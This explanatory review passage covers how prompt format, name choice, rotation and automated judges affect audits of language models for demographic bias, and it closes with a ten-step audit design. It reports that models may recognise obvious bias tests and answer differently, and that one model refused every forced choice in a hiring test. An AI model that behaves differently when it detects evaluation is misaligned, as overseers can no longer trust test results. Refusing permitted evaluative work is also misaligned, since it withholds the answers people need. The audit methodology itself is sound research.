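A paired test of a newly installed system would miss all of this, because the system's memory is still empty. A tester could instead start many copies, let each build up a history of hires and results, and pause them at intervals to run paired tests with the memory set to read-only. The average size of the gap between groups within each copy would show whether experience had made the system treat equal applicants differently. Copies whose stored results omit the applicants' groups would show how large a gap to expect from noise and from any preferences the model already had.

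## How the design of a test changes its result

The question used to test a model for bias can determine which group the model appears to favour. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to judge 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The claimants' names suggested White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men or women. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

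| Compared with White claimants | Rating one request at a time | Ranking side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower, possibly by chance |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

The models favoured minority claimants in one format and penalised some of them in the other, though the reversal is clear only for Asian claimants. All these effects are small. When the models divided the money, the largest average racial gap was $121, while claimants whose hardship had an outside cause got $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

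Other formats can also give opposite results. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models. When the models had to choose between two equal candidates, they tended to pick women over men, and picked the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions. But when they wrote freely about people in various occupations, their descriptions stayed close to gender stereotypes.

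Eight of these tests gave usable scores for comparing models, but they agreed no better than chance about which models were the most biased. Their coefficient of agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison covered only nine models, so it could have missed weak agreement. Even so, a score on one test is a poor basis for an employer's choice of vendor.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

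*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, by Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran, tests whether Lukk's reversal occurs outside charity. The researchers took 12 cases each in hiring, lending and emergency triage from AgentFairBench and paired each case with 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated one case from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four cases.

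The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. None of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, for example, the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

A result like this can mean that there is no difference or that the test was too weak to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore ran equivalence tests, which ask whether the data rule out a difference as large as a limit fixed beforehand. They took their limits from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, Black names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points with a standard error of 0.023:

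90% interval = 0.047 ± 1.645 × 0.023 ≈ 0.009 to 0.085

The whole interval lies below 0.090, so the data rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's, though only just.

| Domain | Rating advantage for Black names | Rules out 0.090 points? | Smallest ranking gap the test would usually detect | Rules out 0.067 places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 points | Yes | 0.074 places | Yes |
| Lending | 0.045 | Yes | 0.132 | No |
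| Triage | 0.003 | Yes | 0.232 | No |

The hiring figure for rankings includes 600 sets of four applications that the researchers added after seeing the result for the first 150. In lending and triage, the test could miss a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's.

Even in hiring, the ranking result excludes less than it seems to. It compares Black with White applicants, but the limit of 0.067 is the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, and the study gives no equally precise ranking result for Asian applicants. The study's main planned test has a similar weakness, because it was for a reversal among Black job applicants, although Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

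The rating advantage may also be real. It is about half the size of Lukk's in both hiring and lending. The lending result has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002, but a single result among 36 would need a p-value below about 0.0014 to be significant after correction. An advantage of 0.045 points is the same as giving one extra point to about one applicant in 22.

To check their analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The effects in dispute are about this size, so the equivalence tests are the stronger evidence.

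Adding an artificial disparity to the rankings tests whether the statistical analysis can find it, but not whether the models detected the names, which the researchers did not measure. Secretly instructing a model to favour one group, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, tests both.

The researchers also reran Lukk's own requests on their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as in the original results, but both intervals included zero. Something about the charity cases may therefore cause the reversal, but the rerun is too imprecise to confirm it.

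### Obvious and disguised comparisons

When Lukk gave models several requests that differed only in the claimant's name, they nearly always divided the money equally. When the names varied by race, the median model did so every time, but it did so only 2% of the time when each name came with a different story. The average racial gap was $36 when only the names differed and $121 when the stories differed too. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise an obvious test and respond as they have learned to.

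Disguising a comparison introduces differences between the stories, so the tester has to rotate them. This is Lukk's pattern for four requests.

| | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Set 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| Set 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
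| Set 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each group appears once in every position in the list and once with every story, so a difference between the groups' averages can't come from a better position or a better story.

Part of the $121 may still be noise, because Lukk averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction. If the amounts given to comparable requests had a standard deviation of $700, two groups of 120 requests would differ by about $70 on average even if names had no effect. Equal splitting removes this noise from the obvious comparisons, so the contrast between $36 and $121 may look more meaningful than it is.

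A placebo swap shows how large a gap the test's design produces by itself. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's four kinds of ranking was a placebo swap. They also asked the models afterwards what each request was for.

| The four cases | What varies | Ranked as tied | Called a bias test (multiple choice) | Called a bias test (own words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
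| Different quality | Race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality | Names within one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied applications that were identical except for one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby, so a tie does not show that a model is hiding a racial preference. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the right answer when applications are otherwise identical. These comparisons cannot be used to tell how a model would rank applicants who differ in other ways, so the study's ranking results come only from the disguised sets.

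Lukk's ranking prompt did not allow ties, but models still gave tied ranks in 6.8% of the obvious comparisons by race. Including those answers barely changed Lukk's results. When a model must rank identical requests, it has little basis for ordering them except their position. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that forcing an order may cause part of the reversal.

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standard deviations, this is about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings (0.094 against 0.049), though the difference could be chance. A test that always listed the White applicant first would give that applicant an advantage larger than the whole ranking penalty that Lukk found.

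Uneven pairing of names and cases can distort results even more. The researchers found this when they tested whether rewording the prompt changed the ratings. With one new wording, Black names averaged 3.01 points and White names 3.43. Because 12 and 40 share a common factor, rotating the 40 names through the 12 applications had matched each application with only some of the names, and had paired Black names with weaker applications. After the researchers spread each group's names evenly across the applications, Black names averaged 3.23 and White names 3.17.

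### Whether a model recognises a test

To measure whether the models recognized the bias test, the researchers showed each model its earlier prompt in a new session and asked what the prompt was for. When the question listed five possible answers, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, the models chose that answer for 70% of the disguised rankings and 74% of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic comparison. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the disguise had failed. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised rankings as bias tests.

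The multiple-choice question probably introduced the idea into the models' answers. The open question may miss some cases of recognition, and the researchers scored its answers with a keyword list that they had not checked against human judgement. Neither question shows what information the model used to rank the applicants.

The results also can't show whether models treat applicants equally because they recognise a test. The sets that the models usually recognised were also the ones with identical applications, so either feature could explain the equal treatment. Separating the two would require identical applications that models don't recognise as a test, or disguised applications that they do.

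### What the null result leaves open

Vohra and Ravikiran asked for whole numbers only and switched reasoning off for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose provider didn't allow it, so that model reasoned at its lowest setting. They also had the models submit decisions through a software function, as an agent would, and found no significant gap. Each decision was still a single model call, without multiple stages or a memory.

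In a small rerun of the hiring ratings with two models using reasoning, the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the change may be due to chance. Lukk also suppressed reasoning. Neither study can establish how models behave in multi-step decisions, especially since Pan and colleagues found that reasoning makes individual answers less stable.

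### Which groups and details the prompt includes

*Beyond the Binary*, by Huang, Shamim and colleagues, tested six models on 1,388 car insurance claims, each with a photograph of the vehicle. The gender field was set to male, female, non-binary or not specified. Some prompts also included a first name, a written account of the accident, or both. These combinations gave 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations in total.

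When the prompt included both the name and the account, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Across all versions, nine comparisons were significant, seven of them for GPT-4o. When the prompt included a name, GPT-4o often awarded $142 to $288 more to claimants whose gender was not specified. When the prompt included the account but not the name, that difference was no longer significant, but GPT-4o awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men.

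The four gender categories make six pairs, and five of those pairs include non-binary claimants, claimants who do not specify a gender, or both. If the nine significant results were spread evenly over the six pairs, 7.5 of them would involve these two groups. The researchers conclude that bias is concentrated among these groups because eight of the nine involve them, but that is only slightly more than an even spread would produce.

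The study also used only one name per category, and "Taylor" always appeared with "not specified". GPT-4o may therefore have responded to the name rather than the missing gender. Huang and colleagues also did not directly test whether gaps differed between prompts. An insurer should still test every value its gender field allows, using the information in its real prompts, because testing only men and women under one prompt does not measure gaps for other gender values or prompts.

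### Names that also signal class

Names can signal class as well as race. Morla and colleagues tested which race and class models associated with the names in AgentFairBench. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the class they associated with a name tended to follow race.

The direction of a class effect is hard to predict. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may associate a surname with elite universities without favouring it in a later decision. Models overwhelmingly chose working-class candidates in the tests by Guey and colleagues, so a preference for Black names could be partly a preference for people who seem poorer.

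Lukk chose names that people had rated as similarly competent and hard-working, but did not match them for class. This is an especially serious problem in a test that involves charity, because a charity might reasonably give more to someone who seems to be in greater need. It might help explain why the rating advantage was larger for charity than for jobs or loans.

Names can suggest class as well as gender or race, so a test can vary class separately. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study set in Chile, combines names that suggest women or men with names that suggest high or low social status. This lets the tester compare women with men at the same apparent status. Separating race from class is harder in the United States, where people are less likely to read the names of better-off Black families as Black.

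Testers can signal race through names or dialect, and the two may give different results. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. Even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that models from nine organisations all devalued text in African American English. Its researchers suggest that training may correct bias that is easy to check, such as a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, but leave less visible bias in place.

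### Automated judges of reasoning

Researchers who study thousands of explanations usually have another model score them. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini score reasoning for bias from 1 (no discernible bias) to 100. They wanted to know whether cheaper ways of running a test change its conclusions.

Testers should report accuracy beside any bias score, because a bias score alone can mislead. Compressing Gemma 4 12B to 4-bit precision improved its average bias score on BBQ from 2.84 to 2.24, but its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 84.8%. The loss came from questions whose answers were in the passage, where accuracy fell by 14.4 points. The compressed model may have declined to answer more often, which would give a judge less to mark as biased.

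El Kady and colleagues used one judge throughout and did not test whether another judge, or a person, would agree with it. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each label 90% of explanations as unbiased. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

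How well automated judges agree with people varies greatly between judges and labels. In *BiasTrace* (2026), the judge's kappa was 0.64 to 0.84 for labels such as an assumption about a group, but 0.30 to 0.46 for two others, including whether the reasoning acknowledged bias. The researchers dropped two further labels because agreement was even lower. One judge in *CoBia* (2025) had an average kappa of 0.10 with human annotators, although it gave the same label as each of two other automated judges about two-thirds of the time.

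The judge in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) did much better, agreeing with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. It also repeated its own stereotype labels 94% of the time, but consistent labels can still be wrong.

A judge can also be biased. If it wrongly flags 10% of fair explanations for one group and 5% for another, the test will show a 5-point gap even if every explanation is fair. Removing names and other group references before the judge reads the text reduces this risk.

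The instructions in El Kady's study also define differential treatment as bias, but a judge that sees one response at a time, like a human reader, can detect such treatment only if it is stated in the response.

### A minimum design for a multi-step audit

1. Test the complete system with the prompts, reasoning settings, tools and memory it will use. Realistic company details alone can create a gap that a simpler prompt does not show, and testing one stage misses what the other stages add.

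2. Use the system's own decision format, and add a second format as a check. If the system ranks applicants, include disguised comparisons, because identical applications mostly produce ties. Rotate names, cases and positions so that no group gets better cases or better places.

3. Use many names for each group and at least one other signal of group membership. A few names can carry associations of their own, and no single signal separates race from class.

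4. Submit unchanged cases repeatedly and include a placebo swap, so that neither run-to-run noise nor sensitivity to small edits passes for bias. With more than two groups, the noise estimate has to cover the same number of versions as the comparison. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) ran each of its 216 configurations 25 times.

5. Choose the main comparison and the smallest gap that matters before collecting data. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap in yes-or-no decisions, the number of independent pairs is roughly 7.8 × flip rate / gap². With a flip rate of 6%, a 3-point gap requires about 520 pairs. If extra steps raise the flip rate to 20%, it requires about 1,740. Report an interval for the gap, so that a null result shows how large a difference remains possible.

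6. Plant a known bias in one stage and check whether the audit finds it in the final decisions. Without this check, a null result might only mean that the signal never reached the model or that the measure was too weak.

7. Save the text that passes between stages, then exchange it between the two versions of a case to find which stage causes a gap.

8. Check any automated judge against people who do not know the applicant's group. Judge errors that differ between groups look like bias in the system.

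9. Count refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced choice in the gender hiring test by Guey and colleagues. Treating those refusals as unbiased decisions would reward the model for not answering, and leaving them out would hide how it behaves.

10. Repeat the audit after any change to a model, a prompt or another component, and at intervals if the system has a memory, because an earlier result may no longer describe the system in use.
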